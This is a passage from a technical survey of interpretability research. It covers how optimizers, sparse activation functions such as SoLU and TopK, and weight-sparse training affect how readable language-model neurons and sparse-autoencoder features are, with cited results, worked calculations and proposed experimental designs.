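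A lower rank is also ambiguous, because it doesn't measure how many features share the remaining dimensions. Nor is it clear that second-order optimizers generally lower the rank. Muon, which is in effect Shampoo without history, raised it in Jha and Reagen's language models, and Shampoo itself had mixed results in Singh's matrix-recovery problem. Ravi and Sridhar report in *Pre-Normalization Momentum Governs Optimizer-Induced Rank Bias* that Adam reliably finds low-rank solutions when a model has to learn a matrix as a product of several others, while RMSProp doesn't. They attribute the difference to the momentum that Adam applies before scaling the gradient. A diagonal optimizer such as Adam can therefore produce a low rank too, and the task and the details of the optimizer seem to matter more than whether it is second-order.

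The most direct test would be to compare AutoInterp scores for networks trained with each optimizer. The shuffled-pixel experiment used only 100 hidden neurons, so a person could have examined every one. Pascanu and colleagues were studying forgetting, and they didn't try to describe what the neurons responded to, either by hand or with an automated system.

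## Whether a change of optimizer makes features easier to read

Changing the optimizer can remove most outlier channels, spread activations over more directions and alter which patterns a network relies on. To find out whether it also makes a language model easier to read, researchers would have to train otherwise identical models with different optimizers and compare their AutoInterp scores, SAEs or circuits. No published study appears to have done this. The closest studies use probes or very small networks, or vary some other part of training.

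### The closest direct tests

*Muon Learns More Robust and Transferable Features than Adam* compares the best-matched language models, which have 124 and 354 million parameters and learning rates tuned separately for each optimizer. But the models were matched by training budget rather than loss, so the wider probe margins in the Muon models may partly reflect better predictions. The margins also measure only how well the probes separate known labels.

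The paper's rank measurements are hard to interpret too. In the smaller model, the average effective rank of a layer's activations was 11.1 with Adam and 16.0 with Muon, out of 768 dimensions. The ten strongest directions accounted for 86% of the total squared size with Adam and 83% with Muon. Because a few directions dominate in both models, we can learn little from effective rank about the many weaker directions that could also carry features.

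*Deriving Decoder-Free Sparse Autoencoders from First Principles* (Oursland, 2026) compared Adam with SGD on a single layer of 64 units, trained without labels on images of handwritten digits. At the highest learning rate, Adam reached a loss of −1,420 and SGD reached −967 (lower is better). But a linear classifier that used the units' outputs to identify the digits was 93.1% accurate with Adam and 93.5% with SGD. Oursland concludes that a lower loss didn't mean better features, and leaves open what Adam was improving.

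It may have been little more than scale. The loss includes the term

$$-\sum_{j=1}^{64}\log \mathrm{Var}(d_j)$$

where $d_j$ is the output of unit *j*. Multiplying every output by *c* lowers this term by $128\ln c$ and barely affects the rest of the loss. A factor of about 34 would therefore account for the whole gap of 453 without changing which images activate any unit. Next-token loss has no comparable loophole, so the result may not carry over to language models. The accuracy test also had little room to show a difference, since a linear classifier gets about 92% from the raw pixels. In a separate experiment with Adam, Oursland displayed the units' weights as images, and they looked like recognisable digits. Doing the same for SGD would have come closer to a test of legibility.

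Other training choices can affect SAEs. *Weight Decay Shapes Representation Geometry* trained 64 small image transformers on traffic signs with various settings. Weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at each step, mattered most. The SAEs kept reusing the same small set of features when weight decay was below about 0.01, and found more diverse features above that value. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) reports that the training method also strongly affects how interpretable model organisms are. These are models that researchers have deliberately given a known quirk. The optimizer could therefore plausibly have an effect too, but neither result indicates which optimizer would be best.

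### Ordinary neurons as the baseline

An optimizer designed to make features easier to read has to improve on ordinary networks, whose neurons are more useful for interpretation than many researchers had assumed. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for the neurons that make verbs agree with their subjects in Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta. After "The secretaries near the cars", for example, the model should prefer "have" to "has". They estimated how much each neuron contributed to this preference, kept the top-scoring ones, and replaced every other neuron's activation with its average.

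About 200 neurons, out of roughly 459,000 in the model, gave near-perfect faithfulness and completeness. The same neuron at two token positions counts as two. Circuits made of SAE features were no smaller at the same faithfulness.

The result depends on where the researchers measured. Earlier comparisons mostly used the MLP's output, $W_{\text{down}}h$, instead of the neuron activations $h$. Each layer of Llama 3.1 8B has 14,336 neurons, and the down-projection $W_{\text{down}}$ mixes them into 4,096 output coordinates. An active neuron adds its column of $W_{\text{down}}$ to the output, which generally changes all 4,096 coordinates, so a function that needs only one neuron can seem to need thousands of parts. Measuring $h$ instead made the circuits about 100 times smaller.

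The difference in circuit size also depended on the scoring method. Neuron circuits were still somewhat larger than SAE circuits with Integrated Gradients, a common method that averages gradients along a path between two inputs. The gap closed with RelP, which treats each nonlinearity as a fixed multiplier and needs only one backward pass through the network. Neurons were also competitive with SAE features in two of Google's Gemma 2 models.

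This baseline is especially relevant to optimizers because the output coordinates belong to the residual stream, where Adam's outlier channels appear. Rotating the stream and adjusting the neighbouring matrices to match doesn't change the neurons' activations. An optimizer could therefore remove all the special axes from the stream without changing the size of the neuron circuits. To change their size, it would have to change what the neurons compute.

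A small circuit can still be hard to read. In one of the agreement tasks, the researchers inspected the top-scoring neuron at the subject and found that it responds to plural subjects in English, but its automatic description was "direct references to objects or concepts". In another example, where the model had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas, the circuit had 257 neurons, and the researchers picked out 23 with particularly meaningful descriptions. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that reasonably complete circuits still have too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

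Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, compared neurons with transcoders, which are separately trained networks that imitate an MLP layer using sparse features. They used an automated test of how easily one unit's activating examples can be told apart from another's. Neurons did about as well as transcoder features on their strongest activations, but worse when the test included weaker ones. Transcoders were also much better at representing specific two-word phrases. The best-matching transcoder feature responded most strongly to the intended phrase in 75.6% of cases, while neurons almost never did.

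This helps explain why *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), which describes work from 2024 on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, found randomly chosen SAE features much easier to interpret than randomly chosen neurons. A typical neuron can be hard to interpret over its full range of activations even if a few hundred strongly active neurons are enough for a particular task. An optimizer that made neurons' weaker activations easier to interpret would be useful, but a test based only on the strongest activations would not detect the improvement.

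### How much SAEs vary without any change of optimizer

Two SAEs trained on the same model can find different features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs with 131,000 features on one MLP of Llama 3 8B, changing only the random seed, which sets the starting weights. The SAEs shared only 30% of their features across seeds. If SAEs from an Adam model and a Muon model shared 30% of their features in a similar test, that would not be evidence of a difference between the optimizers. Comparing the two models would also require a corrective rotation first, as it did for the copies of Pythia-70m.

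How much SAEs disagree varies a lot with the set-up. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs, each with 16,384 features, on one layer of GPT-2. On average, a feature from one SAE reappeared in about 75% of the others. The model, the number of features and the matching rule all differ from Paulo and Belrose's, so neither figure is a universal noise level.

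The features that rarely reappeared still spanned similar subspaces in different SAEs, so the disagreement between SAEs is not purely random. This suggests that each SAE divided up the same region in its own way. Removing these features had little effect on reconstruction or next-token prediction. Their automatic descriptions mostly mentioned fragments of words, capital letters and punctuation, while those of stable features more often involved phrases, grammar or meaning. An optimizer that increased the share of stable features would therefore be useful, provided the increase appeared across several SAEs and several copies of the model.

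Many of the stable features closely match single neurons. In their transcoders for one layer of Gemma 3 4B, Shabalin and Piotrowski counted features that closely matched a single neuron's input and output directions. With 32,000 features, about 9,800 reappeared under another seed, and 7,600 of those matched a neuron. With a million features, 22,000 reappeared, and 10,500 of those matched. Neurons are a useful reference for comparing optimizers because they don't depend on the random seed of a second network.

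The amount of data used to train an SAE also affects which features it finds. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs trained on small amounts of data with references trained on activations from 500 million tokens. In one set-up for Gemma 2 2B, 2% of features closely matched the reference with 5 million tokens of training data, and 29% did with 50 million. Reconstruction was already close to the reference with much less data, and AutoInterp scores sometimes fell as data increased. Two SAEs can therefore score about equally well but find quite different features.

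Ghosh and colleagues also found that selecting activation vectors far apart from one another, instead of at random, raised AutoInterp scores in 79% of comparisons but generally worsened reconstruction. The selected vectors were larger, by 29% on average at the smallest budget for Gemma 2 2B, but also more diverse, so size may not be what raised the scores. Still, the scores rose without any change to the language model. An optimizer that changes the distribution of activation sizes might likewise shift AutoInterp scores without making the model's features any clearer.

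### What a reader could gain or lose

The best argument for removing outliers is that they interfere with interpretability tools. Suppose one coordinate is about 60 on every input and varies by 5%, or 3. A difference of 3 contributes as much to the distance between two activation vectors as nine ordinary coordinates that each differ by 1, so searches for similar activations may mostly reflect the outlier. SAEs have the same problem, as Delisle and Tan showed for models in which one direction accounted for nearly all the variance.

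For an optimizer to help with this, it has to make the dominant direction weaker, since a rotation *R* leaves all distances the same. An SAE can absorb the rotation too. Suppose it computes its features as $z=\sigma(W_{\text{enc}}h+b_{\text{enc}})$ and reconstructs the activations as $\hat h=W_{\text{dec}}z+b_{\text{dec}}$. For the rotated activations $Rh$, we can replace its weights with

$$W'_{\text{enc}}=W_{\text{enc}}R^{\top},\qquad W'_{\text{dec}}=RW_{\text{dec}},\qquad b'_{\text{dec}}=Rb_{\text{dec}}$$

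Every feature then activates exactly as before, and the reconstruction error stays the same size. The best possible SAE for a rotated stream is therefore as good as the best one for the original. SAEs trained in practice might differ a little, because researchers often train them with Adam, whose updates depend on the choice of axes.

Preprocessing may also remove much of the benefit of changing the optimizer. Ghosh and colleagues' training recipe already discards activation vectors more than ten times the reference size, and Delisle and Tan's method subtracts the dominant direction. Both take far less compute than retraining a language model. An optimizer that removes outliers would have to improve SAEs beyond what these methods achieve.

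On the other hand, removing coordinate preferences could make some features harder to find. If a residual-stream coordinate represented "this text is in French", anyone could read it directly. After a fixed rotation *R*, someone who knew *R* could recover the feature with one matrix multiplication, but without *R*, a researcher would have to search for the right directions. A rotation of 768 dimensions has 294,528 free parameters, which is too many to guess.

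But this loss is probably small in ordinary language models, because there is little evidence that single residual-stream coordinates are readable to begin with. Any larger effects on readability would come from changes that aren't rotations, such as learning a different mix of features or using fewer neurons for each one.

### A fair comparison

A useful experiment would start with models small enough to train many times. A 160-million-parameter model trained on 20 tokens per parameter needs about 3 × 10¹⁸ arithmetic operations, which is a matter of hours on one modern data-centre GPU. Four optimizers would help separate the possible causes:

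| Comparison | Main difference |
|---|---|
| Adam and OrthoAdam | Standard axes or random ones |
| OrthoAdam and SOAP | Random axes or axes computed from the gradients |
| SOAP and Muon | Scaling by gradient history or equalised singular values |

All the models should use the same normalisation, preferably with a single shared scale, and treat the embeddings in the same way. Wang and colleagues note that the usual version of Muon leaves the embeddings and the output layer to Adam, so comparing it with a model trained entirely by SOAP would change two things at once. Using Adam for those parts in every model would avoid this. Repeating the experiment with ordinary RMSNorm would then show whether the results also apply to more typical models.

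Each optimizer needs its own learning rate. In the blog post *AdamW or Muon?*, lucaslingle tried five learning rates for each optimizer, each double the last, and compared the models only at the end of their schedules. If the best rate is at the edge of the range, the range should be wider. Weight decay also needs tuning, because the same setting can have different effects at different learning rates. In AdamW, each step multiplies the weights by $1-\eta\lambda$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\lambda$ is the weight decay. With $\lambda=0.1$, a learning rate of 0.001 shrinks the weights by 0.01% per step, and a rate of 0.02 shrinks them by 0.2%. Using one value of $\lambda$ for optimizers with very different learning rates could produce SAE differences like those in the traffic-sign models and make them look like an effect of the optimizer.

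Researchers can compare optimizers at equal loss by training with each one for several different lengths, finishing the learning-rate schedule each time, and plotting legibility against final loss. Several lengths are needed because better optimizers reach a given loss sooner. Training both models for the same time would give them different losses, while stopping one early to match the other would leave its schedule unfinished. If one optimizer's curve is consistently higher where the losses overlap, the difference can't be due to better prediction alone. Models with the same loss would still have seen different amounts of text, so researchers should also report the results for equal training budgets.

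Several SAEs from one model are no substitute for several models. Suppose we train *M* models per optimizer, *S* SAEs per model, and score each SAE on *D* independent samples of features and text. If the three sources of variation are independent, with variances $\sigma_M^2$, $\sigma_S^2$ and $\sigma_D^2$, the difference between two optimizers' average scores has variance

$$2\left(\frac{\sigma_M^2}{M}+\frac{\sigma_S^2}{MS}+\frac{\sigma_D^2}{MSD}\right)$$

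In an invented example, scores have standard deviations of 0.02 between models, 0.01 between SAEs and 0.01 between samples. With one model per optimizer and ten SAEs per model, each scored ten times, the difference between two optimizers has a standard error of 0.029. With five models per optimizer and two SAEs per model, each scored twice, the standard error falls to 0.014 with a fifth as many scoring runs. Making the SAEs more stable would also help. In *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, a penalty on large SAE weights, together with two other constraints, greatly improved consistency between seeds on handwritten digits.

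The researchers should choose their measures before seeing the results. One good choice is the size of neuron circuits at a fixed faithfulness, with the same tasks and scoring method for every model. Another is the AutoInterp score for neurons over their full range of activations, compared with the score for shuffled descriptions. For SAEs, they could measure the share of features that reappear across seeds, with and without the dominant directions. They could also fine-tune every model to have the same quirk, so that the right answer is known, and measure what fraction of the active SAE features relate to it, as *The Model Organism Lottery* does.

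Plausible measures can still fail. *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (2026) argues that a good measure of polysemanticity should show a particular trade-off with sparsity and reconstruction error, and finds that most widely used measures don't show it adequately. *SplInterp* (2025) cites a finding that SAEs trained on transformers with random weights get AutoInterp scores very similar to those for trained models. The experiment should therefore include an untrained model, and any measure that can't distinguish it from the trained ones shouldn't be used to rank optimizers.

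Continuing to train an existing Adam-trained model with Muon would take less compute than training a new one from scratch, but it would test the effect of switching optimizers partway through. *Optimizer-Model Consistency* (2026) finds that models forget less when fine-tuning uses the same optimizer as pretraining, so switching could damage existing features as well as create new ones.

If SAEs trained on SOAP models lose their advantage once researchers remove the dominant directions from every model, preprocessing can provide the same benefit. Smaller neuron circuits at equal loss and faithfulness would be stronger evidence that the optimizer helps, because rotating the residual stream can't produce them. Researchers would still have to check whether people can understand the neurons in those circuits.

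## Activation functions that keep few neurons active

The activation function acts on MLP neurons themselves, while the optimizer influences what they compute only through the path that training takes. Changing the activation function is therefore a more direct way to try to make neurons readable. Several designs let only a few neurons respond to each token. The best evidence that this helps comes from a small model trained on children's stories. Its neurons were much easier to describe than those of an ordinary model with the same loss, but it needed eight times as many neurons per layer. AI developers also use sparse activations in much larger models to save compute, but they have rarely checked whether the neurons became more readable.

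### Why fewer active neurons might mean less superposition

As the pentagon example showed, networks overlap their features more when each feature is rarely present. Limiting the number of active neurons should reduce this overlap.

Suppose a layer has 100 neurons and spreads each feature over 10 of them. If only 8 neurons can be active for each token, the layer can't fully represent even one feature. If each feature had its own neuron, the layer could represent eight at once. The limit therefore favours features that use few neurons. It doesn't guarantee one neuron per feature, because a network could represent each feature with a pair of neurons, and 100 neurons form 4,950 pairs. A single neuron could also respond to several features that never occur together.

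### SoLU and the features it may have hidden

SoLU, the softmax linear unit from Anthropic's 2022 study, makes neurons compete. Many transformers at the time used GeLU, a smooth relative of ReLU that multiplies each neuron's input by a number between 0 and 1. GeLU computes that number from the neuron's own input, while SoLU computes it from the whole layer:

$$\text{SoLU}(x)=x\cdot\text{softmax}(x),\qquad \text{softmax}(x)_i=\frac{e^{x_i}}{\sum_j e^{x_j}}$$

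For the input (4, 1, 4, 1), the softmax gives multipliers of about 0.476 for the large values and 0.024 for the small ones.

| Input | Output of SoLU |
|---|---|
| (4, 1, 4, 1) | (1.91, 0.02, 1.91, 0.02) |
| (1, 1, 1, 1) | (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25) |
| (2, 0, 0, 0) | (1.42, 0, 0, 0) |

The inputs (1, 1, 1, 1) and (2, 0, 0, 0) both have length 2, but their outputs have lengths 0.5 and 1.42. So a feature has more effect on later layers if it lies along one neuron than if it is spread over four.

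Models with SoLU alone performed about as well as ordinary models 30–50% smaller, and the drop in performance was greater for larger models. Anthropic recovered the performance by adding a LayerNorm after the activation function. With that addition, models of up to 50 billion parameters performed like ordinary models 0.95 to 1.05 times their size, and training slowed by less than 1%.

Some of the researchers read text that strongly activated a neuron, without knowing which model the neuron came from. They spent a minute or two on each of 60 neurons per model and marked a neuron interpretable if one rule explained at least 80% of its strongest activations. The share of interpretable neurons rose from about 35% to about 60% in models with 1 to 40 layers. One neuron responded to text in base64, an encoding common in web addresses, and others responded to the word "die" only in German, only in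 Dutch or only in Afrikaans.

In the 64-layer model, the share rose only from 33% to 42%. With 60 neurons per model, that gap is about one standard error, so it could easily be chance. In smaller models, part of the gain seems to come from the extra LayerNorm, because a 16-layer model with the LayerNorm but without SoLU scored about halfway between the ordinary model and the SoLU one.

A more serious concern is that the LayerNorm can undo SoLU's penalty on spread-out features. For example, SoLU shrinks the input (1, −1, 1, −1), which uses all four neurons equally, to (0.44, −0.06, 0.44, −0.06). LayerNorm then subtracts the mean, 0.19, and divides by the standard deviation, 0.25, which restores (1, −1, 1, −1). Researchers who look at the activations before the LayerNorm therefore see a weaker pattern than the one the next matrix receives.

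Anthropic found signs that this happens in trained models. In an informal, unblinded check, one researcher sorted about a thousand examples for a neuron that seemed to respond to "left" and "right". Many more of the neuron's weak activations came from unrelated text after the LayerNorm than before it. Performance also recovered once the network could use superposition again, which suggests that the spread-out features help prediction. SoLU may have made some features easier to read but others harder to notice.

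Anthropic later became more pessimistic about the test, because a neuron's strongest activations can share a theme even when its weaker ones don't. A design that encourages strong activations to share a theme can therefore score well on it without making neurons monosemantic.

### Polysemantic neurons without superposition

Bricken and colleagues tried a much stricter limit, training models in which only one neuron could be active at a time. That rules out superposition, yet neurons were still polysemantic. They explain why with a toy model that has a single neuron, which is either on or off. Its data has four features, A to D, which are equally common, never occur together, and each determine a different next token.

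If the neuron responds only to A, the model predicts A perfectly and has to guess among three tokens the rest of the time. Its average loss is $\tfrac34\ln 3\approx0.82$. If the neuron responds to both A and B, the model always has to guess between two tokens, and its loss is $\ln 2\approx0.69$, so the polysemantic neuron gives better predictions. Bricken and colleagues conclude from this argument and their experiments that changes to the architecture can't produce a fully monosemantic language model.

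The toy example depends on having too few neurons, however. With three neurons, one could respond to each of A, B and C, all three could be inactive for D, and the loss would be zero. Real text probably has more useful features than any practical layer has neurons, so some features are likely to keep sharing neurons, but a wider layer should need less sharing.

A training setting can change how interpretable a network is without changing its loss, at least in toy networks. In *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models* (2022), Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger trained networks to recover 512 features from a random projection onto 64 numbers. Adding neurons made the networks more monosemantic. With 1,024 neurons, networks trained at different learning rates reached the same loss but differed greatly in how many neurons were monosemantic. At the highest rate, 503 of the 512 features each had exactly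 one monosemantic neuron.

Jermyn and colleagues also got this result more reliably by starting each neuron with a bias of about −1, so that only strong inputs activated it. Even the most monosemantic networks kept about 64 highly polysemantic neurons. But these networks minimised squared error, which doesn't necessarily reward features sharing neurons as the next-token loss does in Bricken and colleagues' example. Researchers therefore needed a language model to test whether a wide layer with few active neurons would be readable.

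### The Sparse Transformer

Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, trained such models on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories written by GPT-4. Their models have five layers and a residual stream of 256 coordinates. Each MLP computes

$$\text{MLP}(x)=V_{\text{out}}\,\text{TopK}\big(\text{ReLU}(V_{\text{in}}x)\big)$$

where TopK keeps the *K* largest activations and sets the others to zero. If *K* is 2, for instance, (5, 1, 3, 2) becomes (5, 0, 3, 0). SoLU only weakens the smaller activations, but TopK removes them, and here no LayerNorm follows that could restore them.

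Each layer has 256 × *M* neurons. The researchers trained 35 models, one for each combination of seven widths (*M* from 1 to 64) and five settings of *K* (8, 16, 32, 64 or no limit), on about 4.9 billion tokens each. They studied the model with *M* = 32 and *K* = 8 most closely. It has 8,192 neurons per layer, and about 0.1% of them are active on any token.

The AutoInterp detection tests covered 100 random neurons from each of four models. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, wrote a description of each neuron and did the scoring, using 20 new passages per neuron, half of which activated the neuron. Random guessing would score 0.5.

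| Model | AutoInterp score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Dense, *M* = 1 | 0.565 | 0.51–0.61 |
| Dense, *M* = 4 (equal loss) | 0.605 | 0.55–0.65 |
| Dense, *M* = 32 (equal width) | 0.667 | 0.61–0.72 |
| Sparse, *M* = 32, *K* = 8 | 0.866 | 0.82–0.91 |

Extra width seems to help a little, but most of the improvement comes from TopK. The test also sampled passages in proportion to how strongly they activated the neuron, so it included more than the extreme cases the SoLU judges relied on. When the researchers inspected 20 random neurons themselves, they found a recognisable pattern in each. One responds to planning verbs, one to loud noises, and one to the moral at the end of a story.

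Circuits in the sparse model are small. After "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", the model gives "eat" a probability of 98%. Keeping 11 MLP neurons and setting the rest to zero preserved 96% of that probability. Removing those 11 instead left 20% of it, while removing 11 random neurons had almost no effect. Across 16 prompts, the median number of neurons needed to preserve 95% of the probability was 12, although one prompt needed 49 and 50 weren't enough for another.

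Some of these circuits are incomplete. For a sentence ending in "mirror", three neurons were enough to preserve the prediction, but removing them left 90% of its probability, so other neurons must support the same answer.

The circuits are also small partly because only 40 neurons in the whole model are active on each token, so a ten-token prompt involves at most 400 neuron activations. Korznikov and colleagues don't give circuit sizes for a dense model, so it's hard to tell how much TopK reduced them. Arora and colleagues showed that ordinary neurons already give fairly small circuits in Llama 3.1 8B. The benefit of the Sparse Transformer may be that people can understand the neurons in a circuit, and the AutoInterp comparison is more direct evidence of that than circuit size is.

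### Using readable neurons to study superposition

Because the model's output at each layer is a sum of eight known vectors, researchers can check whether interpretability tools find the right ones. Korznikov and colleagues trained an SAE and a transcoder on one layer, each with as many features as the layer had neurons. They matched each neuron's output vector with the most similar vector each tool had learned. The average cosine similarity was 0.71 for the transcoder and 0.46 for the SAE, where 1 is a perfect match. The SAE could have represented the true vectors exactly, but it learned others that also reconstructed the output well. If tools can miss the right units even under these conditions, a model that doesn't need them would be useful.

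In another experiment, they compressed the same layer into a dense one with 1,024 neurons, an eighth as many, by training the dense layer to reproduce the original's outputs. To see how each sparse neuron was spread across the dense layer, they measured the dense neurons' average activity when that sparse neuron was active. For each sparse neuron, about 20 dense neurons accounted for 80% of this activity. Conversely, about 150 sparse neurons accounted for 80% of the activity associated with each dense neuron, close to the 160 that the eightfold compression would suggest (20 × 8).

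One dense neuron combined four sparse ones that promoted body parts after "own", verbs after "they", the word "again" or "in" after "together", and expressions of time after "upon". The dense neurons' weights also resembled weighted averages of the sparse neurons' weights, with a cosine similarity of about 0.60, compared with 0.15 when the pairs were shuffled.

This is good evidence that compression can turn readable neurons into polysemantic ones. It is weaker evidence about how ordinary models become polysemantic, since the dense layer was trained to imitate a sparse layer rather than to predict text.

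### What equal loss required

The dense model with the same loss has an MLP one-eighth as wide as the sparse model's. The table compares one MLP layer from each, assuming the sparse model skips all multiplications by zero after TopK.

| | Dense, *M* = 4 | Sparse, *M* = 32, *K* = 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 1,024 | 8,192 |
| Weights | about 0.5 million | about 4.2 million |
| Multiplications per token | about 0.5 million | about 2.1 million |

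The sparse layer must compute all of its activations before TopK can select the largest. It therefore multiplies the input by all 8,192 rows of $V_{\text{in}}$ and saves work only when it multiplies by $V_{\text{out}}$. Even in this best case, it does four times as much arithmetic as the dense layer. Counting the attention matrices, which are the same size in both models, the sparse model needs about 5.7 times as many non-embedding parameters as the dense model to reach the same loss.

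Korznikov and colleagues are more optimistic about larger models because of a formula they fitted to all 35:

$$L=1.696\,M^{-0.038}K^{-0.015}$$

Reducing *K* from 64 to 8 multiplies the loss by $8^{0.015}\approx1.03$, a rise of about 3%. To cancel this, the width must grow by a factor *w* for which $w^{0.038}=8^{0.015}$, so

$$w=8^{0.015/0.038}\approx2.3$$

At the rate assumed earlier, making up even a 3% rise takes about 80% more training compute. The factor of 2.3 applies only to a model that is already sparse, whereas going from a dense layer to *K* = 8 required a layer eight times as wide.

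The formula's error is also large relative to the effect it describes. For the main model, it predicts a loss of 1.441, but the measured loss was 1.466. This 1.7% error is more than half the predicted effect of reducing *K* from 64 to 8.

Dead neurons, which almost never activate, limit how much extra width can help. Even though these neurons were reset every 1,000 steps, their share at *K* = 8 rose from 3.5% at *M* = 32 to 22.9% at *M* = 64. Multiplying a width of *M* = 32 by 2.3 would give about 73, which is wider than any model trained.

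All 35 models also used the same random seed, so an unknown share of the differences between them is due to chance. Children's stories have a small vocabulary and simple plots, and 8,192 neurons per layer may be almost enough to represent the features that matter in them. A model trained on general text would have far more features to represent. The researchers acknowledge that a model of this size is too small for abstract reasoning and world knowledge.

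The automated judge is another weak point. If a neuron activates on 0.03% of tokens, always near the word "lesson", those tokens are easy to tell apart from the rest, whether or not the neuron's role in the model is simple. *Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity* points out that a unit can reliably detect one concept without having a single causal role.

AutoInterp can also give high scores to features that training barely shaped. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin et al., 2026) reports AutoInterp scores of 0.90 for fully trained SAEs and 0.87 for partly random ones.

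The judge gave the dense neurons much lower scores, so it doesn't just score every neuron highly. But an untrained Sparse Transformer might also score well, because TopK would make its neurons selective from the start. Testing this would take little compute. The researchers released copies of every model at each tenth of training, so others could also check whether the scores rise as the model learns.

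### Sparsity for speed

Sparse activation is already common in larger models, but to save computation rather than to aid interpretability. If a neuron's activation is zero, the computer can skip its column of $W_{\text{down}}$. In older transformers with ReLU, most neurons are inactive on any given token without special effort. Many newer models lost this advantage when they moved to smoother functions, which rarely give exactly zero.

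Some developers have gone back to ReLU-based functions, including squared ReLU, which squares ReLU's output. *BitSparse* (2026) examined two models that use squared ReLU. It reports that an average of 92.7% of activations are zero in Nemotron-H 8B, an open model from NVIDIA that combines attention with other kinds of layer. In a 162-million-parameter transformer, the share of zeros rose from about 50% at the start of training to 82%.

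Cetin, Peluchetti and colleagues (2026), in *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models*, went much further by combining ReLU with a penalty on the average size of the activations. Their MLPs have a gate, as most recent language models do:

$$h=(W_u x)\odot\text{ReLU}(W_g x)$$

Here ⊙ means multiplying coordinate by coordinate. Each layer of the 1.5-billion-parameter model has 5,632 neurons, of which an average of 911 were active without the penalty and fewer than 30 with it. With the penalty, a 2-billion-parameter model processed text 20.5% faster and trained 21.9% faster, and its average benchmark accuracy was 48.8% rather than 49.1%.

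Cetin and colleagues report that moderate penalties raise loss by less than 2%, which they call negligible. But under the same assumption as before, making up for a 2% increase would take nearly 50% more training compute. The speedup would offset the extra compute only if the actual increase in loss was well below 2%.

Google researchers tackled the cost of choosing which neurons to activate. In the design that You, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Spark Transformer*, introduced, each neuron has two sets of input weights. A neuron's first set reads only *r* of the residual stream's *d* coordinates, and the layer uses the result to pick the top *k* neurons. Only those neurons then read the other coordinates:

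$$\text{MLP}(x)=V\Big(\sigma\big(\text{TopK}(K_1^{\top}x_{1:r})\big)\odot K_2^{\top}x_{r+1:d}\Big)$$

The model calculates a cutoff from the mean and standard deviation of the activations, because sorting thousands of them for every token would slow training severely. The calculation assumes that the activations follow a bell curve, in which case a cutoff about 1.4 standard deviations above the mean keeps 8% of the neurons.

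The Spark Transformer has the same number of parameters as Google's Gemma 2 2B and used the same training recipe. Its MLPs use 1,024 of 2,304 coordinates in the selection step and keep 8% of neurons active, so they need about 28% of the usual arithmetic. Together with a similar change to attention, this made the model up to 1.79 times as fast at generating text on an ordinary processor, with nearly the same benchmark results. In shorter training runs, simply switching Gemma 2 to ReLU or adding TopK raised the loss much more than the Spark Transformer's changes did. Google's later Gemma 3n, an open model for phones and laptops, also uses this kind of cutoff in some layers.

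A similar selection step could reduce the arithmetic in the Sparse Transformer. If the step read half of the coordinates, the MLP would need about twice the arithmetic of the equal-loss dense layer instead of four times. The MLP would still need all the extra weights, and nobody has shown that its neurons would remain as readable.

These models also differ from the Sparse Transformer in ways that matter for legibility. The Spark Transformer keeps 1,106 neurons active per layer, compared with eight in the Sparse Transformer. In both gated designs, one set of weights determines whether a neuron is active, and another can make its activation positive or negative, so the same neuron can promote a token in one context and suppress it in another. An exact description of when a neuron activates would therefore explain only part of what it does.

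You et al. mention that active neurons may correspond to concepts, but they tested only quality and speed. Cetin et al. counted how many neurons were active on different tokens, and found few for fragments of web addresses and many for informative words such as "Vermont" and "formaldehyde". These counts show where the model does more computation, but not what any neuron represents.

A few studies have measured how legible models are after changing the activation function. OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* reports that changing the function improved its automatic explanation scores, and the functions it tested included a sparse one. *Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable* (2025) replaced GELU with ReLU in a small model trained on chess games. The score for how well the model's features could reconstruct the board rose from 0.734 to 0.829, but the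 score for how well single features matched known board properties barely changed (0.424 and 0.418).

Cetin and colleagues' models could be used to test, at a larger scale, whether the result from children's stories also holds for general text. They trained sparse and ordinary versions on the same data with the same settings, at up to 2 billion parameters, and the sparse ones have only a few dozen active neurons per layer. The test would compare the two versions' AutoInterp scores across each neuron's full range of activations.

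## Training with most weights set to zero

Sparse activations limit how many neurons respond to each token, but every active neuron can still read from and write to the whole residual stream. In the Sparse Transformer, each neuron has 256 input weights and 256 output weights, so fully describing eight active neurons takes 4,096 numbers. Weight-sparse training removes connections by forcing most entries of every weight matrix to be exactly zero, which can leave each neuron with so few connections that a person can trace them by hand. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI found that models trained this way use much smaller circuits for simple tasks than ordinary, "dense" models with about the same loss. But the sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as dense ones, and a later replication found that the method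 for extracting circuits can misrepresent what the whole model does.

### Why zeros make circuits easier to trace

Knowing every feature of a dense model wouldn't be enough to trace its circuits. Suppose a neuron responds to the "French" direction, and because of superposition, the "mentions a dog" direction has a cosine similarity of 0.1 with it. The neuron then also picks up a tenth of the dog signal, even if this serves no purpose. Researchers call these accidental links interference weights. They can connect features that never interact on real text, and so suggest a function that doesn't exist, according to an article in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread.

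Leo Gao, who led the OpenAI project, distinguishes sparse activations from sparse circuits in a post titled *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*. In a sparse circuit, most features have no connection to most others. Sparse weights guarantee sparse circuits if the neurons and stream coordinates are themselves the features. Gao sees the absence of interference weights as the method's big advantage and the cost of training as its big drawback.

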